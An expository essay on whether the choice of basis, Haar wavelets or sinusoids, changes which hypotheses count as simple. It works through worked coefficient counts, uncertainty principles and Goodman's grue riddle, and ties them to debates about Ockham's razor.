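# Whether the choice of basis changes which hypotheses count as simple

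## What a basis is and what it means for a hypothesis to be simple

A step function stays at one level and then jumps to another. Describing it can take a single number if it is written as a sum of wavelets (short oscillations, each in one place), but hundreds if it is written as a sum of sine and cosine waves. A pure wave takes fewer numbers to describe with sines and cosines than with wavelets, so which of the two functions is simpler depends on the building blocks used.

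The exchange matters to anyone who prefers the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. This preference is known as Ockham's (or Occam's) razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, and scientists usually read it as advice to choose the simplest theory consistent with the evidence. An Occam-style argument goes further and uses simplicity as the reason to think a hypothesis is more credible or will predict better. Such an argument depends on one hypothesis really being simpler than the other, and the choice of building blocks bears on whether it is.

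### Writing a function in a basis

We can record a function of one variable, such as the temperature in a room over a day, as a list of its values at N evenly spaced moments. With N = 2, the whole function might be the list (3, 1).

The obvious way to specify that list is to state its entries. Another way is to state the average, 2, and half the difference, 1. Nothing gets lost, because the first value is 2 + 1 and the second is 2 − 1. In terms of building blocks:

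(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

A basis is a fixed set of functions such that every function under consideration is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the function's coefficients in that basis. For functions on two points, the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a basis. The function (3, 1) equals 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), so its coefficients are 2 and 1. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) form another basis, in which the coefficients are the function's values, 3 and 1. For N points, every basis has N members, so a function always has N coefficients, though many of them may be zero.

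A basis is orthonormal if its members are perpendicular to one another and each has length one. Two members are perpendicular if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1), where 1 − 1 = 0. A member has length one if the squares of its entries add up to one. For (1, 1) and (1, −1) the squares add up to two, so dividing both by √2 gives them length one. The coefficients of (3, 1) then become 2√2 and √2, or about 2.83 and 1.41. Their squares add up to 8 + 2 = 10, the same as the squares of the original values, 9 + 1 = 10. The sums match because moving from one orthonormal basis to another is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, which leaves all distances unchanged. Two people who write the same candidate function in different orthonormal bases therefore compute the same squared distance between that function and the data, so they agree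 about the fit but can still disagree about how simple the function is.

A function is sparse in a basis if few of its coefficients are non-zero, or few are far enough from zero to matter. Which of two functions is sparser can depend on the basis, even when the functions are defined on only two points. The constant list (2, 2) has two non-zero values, but in the basis of average and half-difference its only non-zero coefficient is the average. The list (3, 0), a spike, has one non-zero value but two non-zero coefficients in that basis, because its average and half-difference are both 1.5.

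Longer signals show the same pattern, though rarely as cleanly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Basis Selection in Function Decomposition* (2005) contrasts a combination of a few pure tones, which can be described by listing the tones and their amplitudes, with a few isolated spikes, which can be described by listing when they happen. If time is continuous, a signal between these extremes generally has infinitely many components in both descriptions. Sometimes a few of those components are enough to approximate the signal well, but not always.

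### Sinusoids and Haar wavelets

A sinusoid is a sine or cosine wave of one frequency. Its amplitude is constant across the whole domain, so it has no particular location. The Fourier basis consists of sinusoids. It contains a constant, then waves that complete one cycle over the domain, then two cycles, and so on up to the highest frequency that N points can represent. Engineers learn this basis early mainly because it simplifies the analysis of linear systems that behave the same way at all times, not because it gives short descriptions of signals. Such a system's response to a single frequency is easy to work out, and its response to a complicated signal is the sum of its responses to the signal's frequencies.

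A wavelet is a short oscillation at one place and one scale. The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, has a positive value over one stretch, the matching negative value over the next stretch of equal length, and zero everywhere else. A Haar basis for eight points has a constant function and seven wavelets: one that is positive over the first four points and negative over the last four, two half as wide (one for each half of the domain), and four that each cover a pair of neighbouring points. Each wavelet's coefficient is proportional to the difference between the represented function's averages over the wavelet's positive and negative stretches.

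The Haar and Fourier bases are the same for two points, since (1, −1) is both the Haar wavelet and the fastest possible wave, but they differ for four. Sinusoids are exact in frequency and spread out in time, single-point spikes are exact in time and spread over all frequencies, and wavelets lie in between. *Basis Selection in Function Decomposition* explains that there is a trade-off between localisation in time and in frequency, and that no basis can be perfectly localised in both.

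### Parameters, description length and capacity

A hypothesis is one candidate function, or one probability distribution, that might account for the data. A family of hypotheses is a set of them, such as all straight lines. Statisticians call a family a model, but scientists also use "model" for the single curve fitted to the data, so the two are easy to confuse. The distinction matters because not all the usual measures of simplicity apply to both.

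The parameter count applies to families. Parameters are the numbers left open until someone fits the family to data. The straight lines y = a + bx have two, and the parabolas y = a + bx + cx² have three. The philosopher Karl Popper tied this count to testability. Refuting the claim that some straight line is right takes at least three data points, and refuting the same claim about parabolas takes at least four. But specific curves such as y = 1 + 2x and y = 1 + 2x + 3x² have no open parameters, and a single observation can refute either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* points out that Popper's measure therefore cannot rank them. One can still compare their sparsity by counting non-zero coefficients, but this requires a stated basis. In the basis 1, x, x², the first curve has two and the second has three.

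Description length applies to a single hypothesis. It is the number of bits needed to specify the hypothesis in a stated description language, meaning any rule that assigns codes to hypotheses. A basis together with a way of writing coefficients is one such language. Suppose a function has 1,024 sampled values and each coefficient takes 16 bits to write. If one coefficient is non-zero, the function takes 26 bits to specify, with 10 to identify the coefficient (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and 16 to give its value. If ten are non-zero, it takes about 238 bits, with 78 to identify the coefficients (there are roughly 2⁷⁸ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,024) and 160 to give their values. If all the coefficients are non-zero, it takes 16,384 bits. These figures leave out the few bits needed to state how many coefficients are non-zero. Kolmogorov complexity uses a general-purpose programming language instead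 of a basis. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a stated universal machine.

Capacity is how many different patterns of data a family can fit, and only families have it. *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?*, a perspective article by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues published in PNAS in January 2025, calls low capacity "parsimony by constraints". In its example, the claim that an untested drug has no effect allows one outcome, while the claim that it has some effect, in either direction and of any size, allows almost any outcome. Apart from noise, a fully specified function fits only its own pattern. This is true of both the step and the wave, so capacity can't separate them unless someone first places each in a family.

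Families with more parameters tend to have more capacity, but not always. The family of curves y = a sin(bx) has only two parameters, yet its capacity is infinite by the standard measure in learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. With b large enough, such a curve oscillates fast enough to pass above or below any number of suitably placed points in any pattern. Dubova and colleagues give quantum electrodynamics as an example of the opposite. It has many theoretical components, so it lacks "parsimony by components" (their term for having few parts), but it is inflexible because its predictions are extremely precise. In practice scientists use whichever measure is at hand. Dubova and colleagues' article, for example, lists both fewer parameters and shorter description length as ways of making a model less flexible.

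The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from ontological parsimony, the number of kinds of things the theory postulates. The two often conflict. Astronomers kept the laws of celestial mechanics simple by postulating another planet, Neptune. Rewriting a step as a sum of sinusoids normally postulates nothing new, so ontological parsimony plays no part in the puzzle. The kind of simplicity that changes with the basis is closer to elegance.

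### More often true, or better at predicting

*Simplicity (in scientific theories)* (Sober 1998) separates the question of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another from the question of why simplicity should affect what anyone believes. Answers to the second question usually rest on one of two claims: that simpler hypotheses are more often true, or that preferring them leads to better predictions. People often conflate these claims, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne did in 1997 when he wrote that the simplest explanation is likelier than its rivals to be true, that its predictions are likelier to be true, and that "simplicity is evidence for truth" is an ultimate principle known without appeal to experience. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes this statement and objects that the criterion is as imprecise as Ockham's. That seems fair, because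 the measures above can diverge widely.

In 1921, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys gave the claim about truth a mathematical form by proposing that simpler equations get a higher prior probability, which is the probability before any data come in (Sober 2026, *Ockham's Razor*). Popper objected that this can break the rules of probability. A circle is an ellipse with one parameter fixed, so if the planets move in circles they also move in ellipses, and the claim about circles cannot be the more probable one. The standard reply is to compare circles with ellipses that are not circles. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why circles should get the higher prior, and probability theory doesn't seem to either.

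For the claim about prediction the main reference is a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Fit a family with k adjustable parameters to N data points, and let log L be the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting member gives to those data. Under standard statistical assumptions,

estimated predictive accuracy = (log L − k) / N

is an unbiased estimate of how well the fitted family will do on new data. Each extra parameter costs one unit of log L. A parabola thus has to make the data more than about 2.7 times as probable as the best straight line does before it becomes the better bet. The reason is overfitting: a flexible family also fits the noise in the sample, and the noise will be different next time.

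Akaike's result does not require the simpler family to contain the truth. Suppose a relation is slightly curved and someone has five noisy measurements of it. The best-fitting parabola will get much of its curvature from the noise, and the best-fitting straight line may well predict the sixth measurement more accurately, although every straight line is false. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who brought Akaike's theorem into this debate, accept that simplicity is here a guide to predictive accuracy and not to truth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sterkenburg's later argument for the razor from statistical learning theory, which by his account also does not assume that the true or best hypothesis is simple.

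### Scientists disagree about the value of parsimony

Scientists disagree about how much weight simplicity deserves. When the editors of a volume on simplicity wrote to 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics, almost all replied that it played a role in their research. But the biologist Francis Crick thought Ockham's razor useful in physics and dangerous in biology. Sober reports that some philosophers consider the razor bunk and others find it indispensable.

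Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is not a universal guide to scientific progress. They argue that a simplification improves predictions when the assumption behind it is right and worsens them when it is wrong. If most new drugs do nothing, assuming that a new drug has no effect gives reliable predictions. Assuming that aspirin has no side effects would be a poor choice, because its effects on the body are well known. There is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than simple models with a few important variables. One of their examples bears directly on the choice of basis. Parsimonious models of brain recordings can produce spurious oscillations when the activity has only drifted slowly in space and time.

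The article also discusses double descent, a finding that counts against the textbook account of overfitting. As the number of parameters grows, prediction error can fall, then rise, then fall again once there are many more parameters than data points. In the article's example, the data come from a polynomial of degree three. Polynomial fits of degree one and twenty predict badly, while fits of degree three and one thousand predict well. This is strong evidence against using the raw parameter count as a guide to prediction, but much weaker evidence against simplicity as such, because the likely explanation is that the fitting procedure favours well-behaved polynomials among the many available. The article suggests that it may be more useful to call the whole modelling process simple or complex, and leaves open how well such fits carry over to entirely new settings.

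The article reviews selected examples and doesn't estimate how often parsimony helps. It recommends using simple and complex models for different jobs, for instance by first fitting a complex model and then compressing it into a simpler one. In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, Winsberg goes further and argues that progress no longer requires simple theories. By contrast, *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defends conciseness, taking its value as a working assumption. It proposes to test this assumption against cases where scientists broadly agree on which theory to choose, and invites counterexamples.

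Both camps need a way to tell which of two models is simpler. Dubova and colleagues concede that "it is often unclear what exactly counts as a component or constraint". Counting is at least easy for a function in a stated basis, because the components are the non-zero coefficients.

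## One step and one wave, each written in wavelets and in sinusoids

Eight points are enough to work through the exchange by hand. The step is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), and the wave is one period of a sine sampled at the same points, (0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. A function's coefficient for one member of an orthonormal basis is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

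### The counts for eight points

These are the eight members of the Haar basis, with the coefficients of both functions.

| Haar basis | Step | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) / √8 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) / √8 | 2.83 | 1.71 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) / 2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1) / 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) / √2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) / √2 | 0 | 0.21 |
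| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0) / √2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) / √2 | 0 | −0.21 |

The step is the widest wavelet multiplied by 2.83, so it has one non-zero coefficient. The sine has seven, one for each wavelet. The coefficient of the constant is zero because the sine's average is zero. Each wavelet's coefficient depends on the difference between the averages over two neighbouring stretches. Because the sine keeps rising or falling, those averages could be equal only if the wavelet were centred exactly on a peak or a trough. No wavelet is, because the peak and the trough fall on sample points and the centre of every wavelet falls between two of them.

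In the real sinusoid basis, the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 (in cycles over the domain) each have a cosine and a sine.

| Sinusoid basis | Step | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| constant: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) / √8 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine, frequency 1: (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71) / 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| sine, frequency 1: (0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71) / 2 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| cosine, frequency 2: (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0) / 2 | 0 | 0 |
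| sine, frequency 2: (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1) / 2 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine, frequency 3: (1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71) / 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| sine, frequency 3: (0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 1, −0.71) / 2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| fastest wave: (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) / √8 | 0 | 0 |

In the sinusoidal basis, the sine has one coefficient and the step has four. The step's even-frequency coefficients are zero because a wave with an even number of cycles repeats in the second half of the domain, where the step has changed sign, so the two halves cancel. Frequencies 1 and 3 remain, and each contributes a sine and a cosine.

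### Longer lists

If N is a power of two, the step has N/2 non-zero sinusoid coefficients, because it uses a sine and a cosine at each of the N/4 odd frequencies below the highest frequency. The sine has N − 1 non-zero Haar coefficients. At N = 1,024, the step takes 1 coefficient in wavelets and 512 in sinusoids, and the sine takes 1,023 in wavelets and 1 in sinusoids.

Adcock, Hansen and Roman (2014), in *A note on compressed sensing of structured sparse wavelet coefficients*, give a formula for the overlap between any Haar wavelet and any sinusoid. The overlap of two basis members is the absolute value of the sum of their entry-by-entry products, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same function up to sign. The formula covers complex sinusoids, each of which combines a cosine and a sine of the same frequency into one complex-valued wave. It shows that the widest wavelet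 overlaps only with odd frequencies, and that the wave of frequency 1 overlaps with every wavelet. Faster waves can have zero overlap with the wide wavelets, and the fastest, (1, −1, 1, −1, …), can be written using only the N/2 narrowest wavelets.

The exact counts depend partly on convention. If the sinusoids all start half a sample spacing earlier, the step no longer needs any cosines, and it takes N/4 sinusoids instead of N/2. The lowest-frequency sine in that shifted basis needs N − 3 wavelets, because the two half-width wavelets are now centred on its peak and trough and so have zero coefficients. Neither change affects the contrast much.

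### Allowing a small error

Most of those hundreds of coefficients are tiny, so leaving them out adds little error. We can measure that error using energy, which is the sum of squared values for a list and the average squared value for a continuous curve. In an orthonormal basis, the energies of the components add up to the total, so the unexplained share of the energy is the share in the omitted coefficients.

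For a continuous square wave, equal to 1 on the first half of the domain and −1 on the second, the sinusoids that appear are sines of odd frequency k, with amplitude

4 / (πk)

The amplitudes fall as 1/k. A sine of amplitude b has energy b²/2 and the square wave has energy 1, so the share of frequency k is

8 / (π²k²)

That is 81% for k = 1, 9% for k = 3 and a little over 3% for k = 5. After the first m odd harmonics, the share left over is 8/π² times the sum of 1/k² over the odd k from 2m + 1 upwards. Replacing the sum with an integral gives 1/(4m) very nearly, and hence

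share left over ≈ 2 / (π²m) ≈ 0.203 / m

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives m ≈ 20. Twenty harmonics leave 1.01% of the energy, and the twenty-first brings the remainder below 1%. The result is almost the same for the sampled step at N = 1,024, where 21 of the 512 non-zero coefficients carry 99% of the energy.

The widest wavelet accounts for 81% of the sine's energy. The half-width wavelets account for none of the continuous curve's energy, the four quarter-width wavelets for another 14%, and the next eight for nearly 4%. If we keep the largest coefficients first, the counts compare as follows.

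| Energy left over, at most | Sinusoids for the step | Haar wavelets for the sine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 21 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 203 | 49 |

So a tolerance of 1% reduces the difference from one coefficient against hundreds to one against about twenty. At 20% the difference disappears, because the step and the sine are then acceptable approximations of each other and each takes one coefficient in both bases. As the tolerance tightens, the step becomes harder to approximate with sinusoids than the sine is with wavelets. Doubling the number of sinusoids halves the energy left over, whereas doubling the number of wavelets cuts it to about a quarter. The step improves more slowly because of its jump. The leftover energy is concentrated there, and a sum of sinusoids overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of its height however many harmonics the sum includes.

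### Moving the jump

The step's single Haar coefficient also depends on the jump being exactly at the midpoint, where the widest wavelet changes sign. If the jump moves one place to the left, giving (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the step needs three wavelets and the constant. At each scale the wavelets divide the domain into separate stretches, and only the wavelet whose stretch contains the jump can have a non-zero coefficient. There are log₂ N scales, so a jump needs at most log₂ N wavelets, which is 3 for eight points and 10 for 1,024.

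Sinusoids treat the domain as a circle, so the step has a second jump where the end meets the beginning. The Haar basis needs no extra wavelets for that jump as long as it falls at the edge of the domain. Rotating the step by one place, to (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), moves the jump inside the domain. The rotated step needs five wavelets at N = 8 and 19 at N = 1,024. At N = 1,024 it still needs 512 sinusoids, since rotation only changes how each frequency divides between sine and cosine.

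If the jumps are not aligned with the wavelets and some error is allowed, the wavelets' lead is smaller than the first count suggested. For a square wave with jumps one third and five sixths of the way along, capturing more than 99% of the energy takes 15 Haar wavelets or 32 sinusoids, because most of the wave's frequencies now need both a cosine and a sine. Capturing more than 99.9% takes 21 wavelets or about 314 sinusoids. The advantage of wavelets for functions with jumps therefore grows with the accuracy demanded, but "one number against hundreds" applies to an aligned jump described exactly.

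### Whether a function can be sparse in both bases

For some pairs of bases, a theorem limits how sparse any function can be in both at once. The original pair is single-point spikes and sinusoids. If a function that is not zero everywhere has p non-zero values and q non-zero coefficients in complex sinusoids, then

p × q ≥ N

David Donoho and Philip Stark published this bound in 1989. At N = 1,024, a function with ten non-zero values must contain at least 103 frequencies.

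An evenly spaced comb meets the bound exactly. When N is a perfect square, one such comb is 1 at every multiple of √N and 0 elsewhere. For N = 16, it is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). It has four spikes and four frequencies (0, 4, 8 and 12), so p × q = 16. For N = 1,024, it has 32 spikes and 32 frequencies.

Such functions are rare. Candès and Romberg, in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions*, point out that the comb depends on a delicate cancellation, and that spikes in the same places but with different heights almost always produce every frequency. If N is prime, there is no comb, and p + q must exceed N. They prove that for most choices of positions and frequencies at general N, p + q has to be of the order of N/√(log N), far above the comb's 2√N. So a typical function that is sparse in spikes is far from sparse in sinusoids.

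Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, extended the bound to any two orthonormal bases. If a signal has p nonzero coefficients in one basis and q in the other, then p × q ≥ 1/μ², where μ is the largest overlap between a member of one basis and a member of the other.

To prove the bound, we scale the function so that its energy is 1, and call its coefficients a₁, a₂, … in the first basis and b₁, b₂, … in the second. The energy is the inner product of the function with itself, meaning the function multiplied by itself and summed. If we write one copy in each basis, 1 becomes a sum, over all pairs, of an a times a b times the inner product of the two basis members. No such inner product is larger than μ in absolute value, so 1 is at most μ times the sum of the |a|'s times the sum of the |b|'s. The squares of the p nonzero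 a's add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at most √p. Likewise, the absolute values of the q nonzero b's add up to at most √q. Hence 1 ≤ μ × √p × √q, which rearranges to the bound.

A smaller maximum overlap μ gives a stronger restriction. The squares of all N² overlaps between two orthonormal bases add up to N, so μ can't be smaller than 1/√N. Spikes and complex sinusoids reach that minimum, and the general bound then gives Donoho and Stark's result. Real sinusoids have a slightly larger maximum overlap with spikes, which weakens the bound to N/2.

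Allowing error does not do away with the restriction. Riegler and Bölcskei (2018), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*, prove a version for functions that are only nearly sparse. If the p largest coefficients in one basis and the q largest in the other each leave out 1% of the energy, the omitted part has one tenth of the function's length, and the bound becomes

p × q ≥ (1 − 0.1 − 0.1)² / μ² = 0.64 / μ²

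For spikes and complex sinusoids at N = 1,024, the product still has to be at least 656.

### Why the bound says little about Haar wavelets and sinusoids

Both bases contain the constant function, whose overlap with itself is 1. So μ = 1, and the theorem gives only p × q ≥ 1, which is true of any function. No stronger bound could hold for every function, because the constant takes a single coefficient in both bases.

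The bound improves only slightly if we set the constant aside and consider only functions with average zero. Adcock and colleagues' formula gives an overlap of about 2/π, or 0.64, between the widest wavelet and the complex sinusoid of frequency 1 when N is large. A real sine combines frequencies 1 and −1, which multiplies the overlap by √2 and makes it 0.90. (Squaring 0.90 gives the 81% of each other's energy that the step and the sine capture.) The bound on pq is then 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Since p and q are whole numbers, their product must be at least 2, which rules out only a function that is a single member of both bases.

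The overlap shrinks at finer scales. Their formula implies that if a function uses only wavelets that cover at most 1/32 of the domain, the number of wavelets needed to write it times the number of complex sinusoids needed is at least 32. For wavelets that cover at most 1/256, the product is at least 256. The restriction is therefore serious only for fine detail, and it rules out almost nothing for broad shapes.

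The same unevenness arises in magnetic resonance imaging, where the scanner measures frequencies and the image is approximately sparse in wavelets. Reconstructing an image from few measurements is easiest when the two bases overlap little. Krahmer and Ward (2012), in *Stable and robust sampling strategies for compressive imaging*, explain that sinusoids and wavelets fail this condition because low frequencies correlate with wide wavelets. They compensate by measuring low frequencies more densely than high ones. *Structured random measurements in signal processing* (2014) notes that very few of the measurement vectors have this high overlap.

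Some functions are moderately sparse in both bases. A square wave with 16 cycles over 1,024 points consists of 16 Haar wavelets side by side. It contains 16 frequencies, all odd multiples of 16, and so takes 32 real sinusoids. With 32 cycles it takes 32 wavelets and 16 sinusoids. The two counts multiply to N/2 for any square wave that is aligned with the wavelets and whose number of cycles is a power of two. These square waves range from the single step, with 1 wavelet and 512 sinusoids, to the alternating wave, with 512 wavelets and 1 sinusoid.

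### Functions that are sparse in neither basis

At N = 1,024, the sum of the original step and the original sine has 512 non-zero coefficients in sinusoids, because the step supplies all the odd frequencies. In wavelets it has 1,023, because the sine supplies everything but the constant. Yet two numbers describe the sum completely if one is the coefficient of the step and the other is the coefficient of the sine. Elad and Bruckstein make the general point that a signal can be sparse when written with members of two bases together and still be highly non-sparse in each basis alone.

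Combining the two bases allows the short description, but the combined set is no longer a basis. It contains 2,048 functions for lists of 1,024 values, so every function has infinitely many descriptions, and finding the shortest takes a search. The uncertainty bound helps for some pairs of bases. Elad and Bruckstein show that if a function has a description with fewer than 1/μ terms, no other description is as short. For spikes and complex sinusoids at N = 1,024, this covers any function with a description of fewer than 32 terms. For Haar wavelets and sinusoids, 1/μ is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The constant function, for example, belongs to both bases and so has two equally short descriptions.

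Pure noise has no short description of this kind. If 1,024 values are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, their coefficients in any orthonormal basis fixed beforehand are also independent draws from that curve, because a rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Leaving out only 1% of the energy therefore requires keeping roughly three quarters of the coefficients, whether they belong to spikes, sinusoids or wavelets. Any given noise has only one nonzero coefficient in an orthonormal basis that includes the noise itself, scaled to unit length, but nobody could write that basis down without first seeing the data.

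### Bases compared with natural languages

Writers on wavelets often compare bases with languages. In *The Mathematical Microscope*, Burke calls a curve and the sum of sines and cosines that equals it "two different representations of the same object in different 'languages'". She quotes Yves Meyer, a founder of wavelet theory, who considers French good for analysis and precision but bad for poetry. Friends tell him Hebrew is better at poetic images, and he thinks the language of the Sámi of northern Europe would be good for talking about snow because it has, by his count, fifteen words for it. Burke reports that some researchers who at first thought wavelets might virtually replace Fourier analysis came to see the two as complementary.

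The comparison with languages fits well in that the step and the wave each have their own word in one basis and need a long paraphrase in the other. It fits less closely in other ways. Translation between bases is exact and mechanical in both directions, unlike translation between Hebrew and French. A speaker can also add words for snow without giving up any others, but adding a step to a basis means removing something else. Pooling wavelets and sinusoids is more like borrowing words from another language, and it also creates synonyms.

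People also choose a basis for reasons other than brevity, such as easier calculation. Joseph Fourier wanted to predict how heat spreads along a metal bar. Writing the problem in sinusoids separates one hard equation into many easy ones, each describing how a single coefficient shrinks. Burke compares this to converting LXXXVI and XLI to 86 and 41 before multiplying them. The Arabic numerals are also shorter, but a short representation doesn't always make calculation easier. *Basis Selection in Function Decomposition* warns that a basis might represent a signal sparsely and still fit badly with the dynamics of interest. Once a signal passes through a nonlinear device, knowing its frequencies is not much help.

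## The view that simplicity belongs to the language and not to the hypothesis

The step needs only one wavelet and the wave only one sinusoid because each is a member of the basis used to describe it. Every function that is not zero everywhere likewise belongs, once rescaled, to some orthonormal basis, and in that basis it has exactly one non-zero coefficient. Relativists about simplicity conclude that a hypothesis is simple or complex only relative to a language, and that anyone who prefers the simpler of two hypotheses is therefore preferring a language.

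### A basis tailored to one function

The Gram–Schmidt procedure builds such a basis, starting with the chosen function divided by its length. It then takes the members of any existing basis in turn and subtracts from each the part that lies along the members found so far. It rescales what is left to length one, or drops the function if nothing is left. Here is the procedure for the list (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3 because 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, using single-point spikes as the existing basis.

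| Starting function | Left after subtraction | New member |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) / 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (8, −2, −2) / 9 | (4, −1, −1) / √18 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) / 2 | (0, 1, −1) / √2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | nothing | none |

The list (1, 2, 2) has the coefficients 3, 0 and 0 in the new basis. The constant list (1, 1, 1) takes one number to describe with sinusoids but two in the new basis.

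The procedure can also make a rival hypothesis look complex. After the first member, the others can point in any directions that are perpendicular to it and to one another. Suppose N = 1,024 and the step is the first member. Part of the sine lies along the step, and we can choose the other 1,023 members so that the rest of the sine is spread evenly over them. The step then has one nonzero coefficient and the sine has 1,024. If we start from the sine instead, the counts are reversed. This works for any two functions that are not multiples of each other, except that a perpendicular pair gives counts of 1 and 1,023.

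No choice of basis makes every function simple. In a basis of N functions, only those N functions and their non-zero multiples have a single non-zero coefficient. Changing the basis changes which functions have such short descriptions, but there are still only N of them, apart from rescaling.

The same trick works for whole theories. If we subtract the right-hand side of each law in a theory from its left, square the differences and call their sum Ξ, the theory becomes one short law, Ξ = 0. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* credits this observation to several writers, including Richard Feynman and his co-authors in 1963, and concludes that every crazy theory that agrees with the data is simple in some ad hoc language.

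An obvious complaint is that the tailored basis cheats. It has the function built into it, so anyone who wants to send the one coefficient to a colleague must first send the basis, and nothing has become shorter. But relativists can answer that sinusoids get the same free ride. We don't count the cost of explaining what a sine is because our colleagues already know. To people who had grown up with the tailored basis, a sine would be the function that needed a long explanation. (Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that explaining one language in terms of another has a fixed cost, however many hypotheses one goes on to describe.)

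### Grue

The classic version of the argument concerns words. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why seeing green emeralds leads us to expect more of them. Call an object grue if someone first observes it before 2050 and it is green, or first observes it after that and it is blue. Call it bleen if it is blue in the first case and green in the second. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colors for emeralds first observed after 2050.

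The grue hypothesis looks more complicated only in a language that takes "green" and "blue" as basic terms, because stating it there requires a date and a switch from one colour to another.

| | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green hypothesis | all emeralds are green | emeralds are grue if first observed before 2050 and bleen if after |
| Grue hypothesis | emeralds are green if first observed before 2050 and blue if after | all emeralds are grue |

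The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain that grue can't be dismissed as an artificial word defined from two others, or because its definition mentions a date. A speaker who starts with grue and bleen has to define green from those two words, and that definition also mentions the date. The length of the shortest sentence expressing a hypothesis depends on the language too. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, observes that the green hypothesis is shorter in a language with only colour words, the grue hypothesis is shorter in a language with only grue and bleen, and the two tie in a language with both.

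Goodman's example is also a change of basis. Suppose we list eight emeralds in order of first observation, four before 2050 and four after, and write 1 for green and −1 for blue. The green hypothesis is then the constant (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the grue hypothesis is the step (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). Multiplying entry by entry by the step translates into grue and bleen, which turns each hypothesis into the other. In sinusoids, the constant needs one coefficient and the step needs four. Multiplying every sinusoid by the step gives another orthonormal basis, in which these counts are reversed. The Haar basis contains both functions, so each needs one coefficient and the hypotheses tie, as they do in Sober's language with both vocabularies.

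In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) argues that the riddle fails because it depends on perfect symmetry. The four colour words are symmetrical, but the symmetry does not automatically extend to the rest of science. Someone who speaks of grue emeralds but keeps our word "wavelength" must admit that grue emeralds reflect different wavelengths depending on when people first observed them. To restore the symmetry, the speaker must also replace "wavelength" and then everything connected with it. Orthonormal bases, by contrast, are exactly symmetrical, because a rotation, possibly with a reflection, turns any one of them into any other. Only information from outside the mathematics, such as what produced the signal, could break this symmetry.

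### Curves that change places

Priest's *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976) applied the problem to curve fitting, where a change of variables can reverse which of two curves is simpler. More generally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any two different functions, one transformation of the coordinate scales makes the first a straight line and the second a curve, and another does the reverse.

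Suppose someone measures y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The line y = x and the parabola y = x² both fit perfectly. A colleague records the same experiment with a different variable,

v = x + x² − y

The line y = x becomes v = x², and the parabola y = x² becomes v = x. The colleague's data are v = 0 and v = 1, and the simplest curve through them is the straight line v = x. Both scientists have drawn the simplest curve through the same two observations, but their predictions differ at x = 2. The first scientist predicts y = 2, while the colleague predicts v = 2, which means y = 2 + 4 − 2 = 4.

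As with grue, we have no more reason to treat one variable as the original than the other, because y = x + x² − v has the same form as the definition of v. The two scientists also agree about fit, since at any given x an error of 0.3 in y is an error of 0.3 in v. The colleague could reach any other prediction in the same way as 4. If we replace x² in the definition of v by x + k(x² − x), which passes through the same two points, the colleague predicts y = 2 + 2k at x = 2, and k can be any number. So the advice to choose the simplest curve is compatible with every possible prediction until someone says which variables to use.

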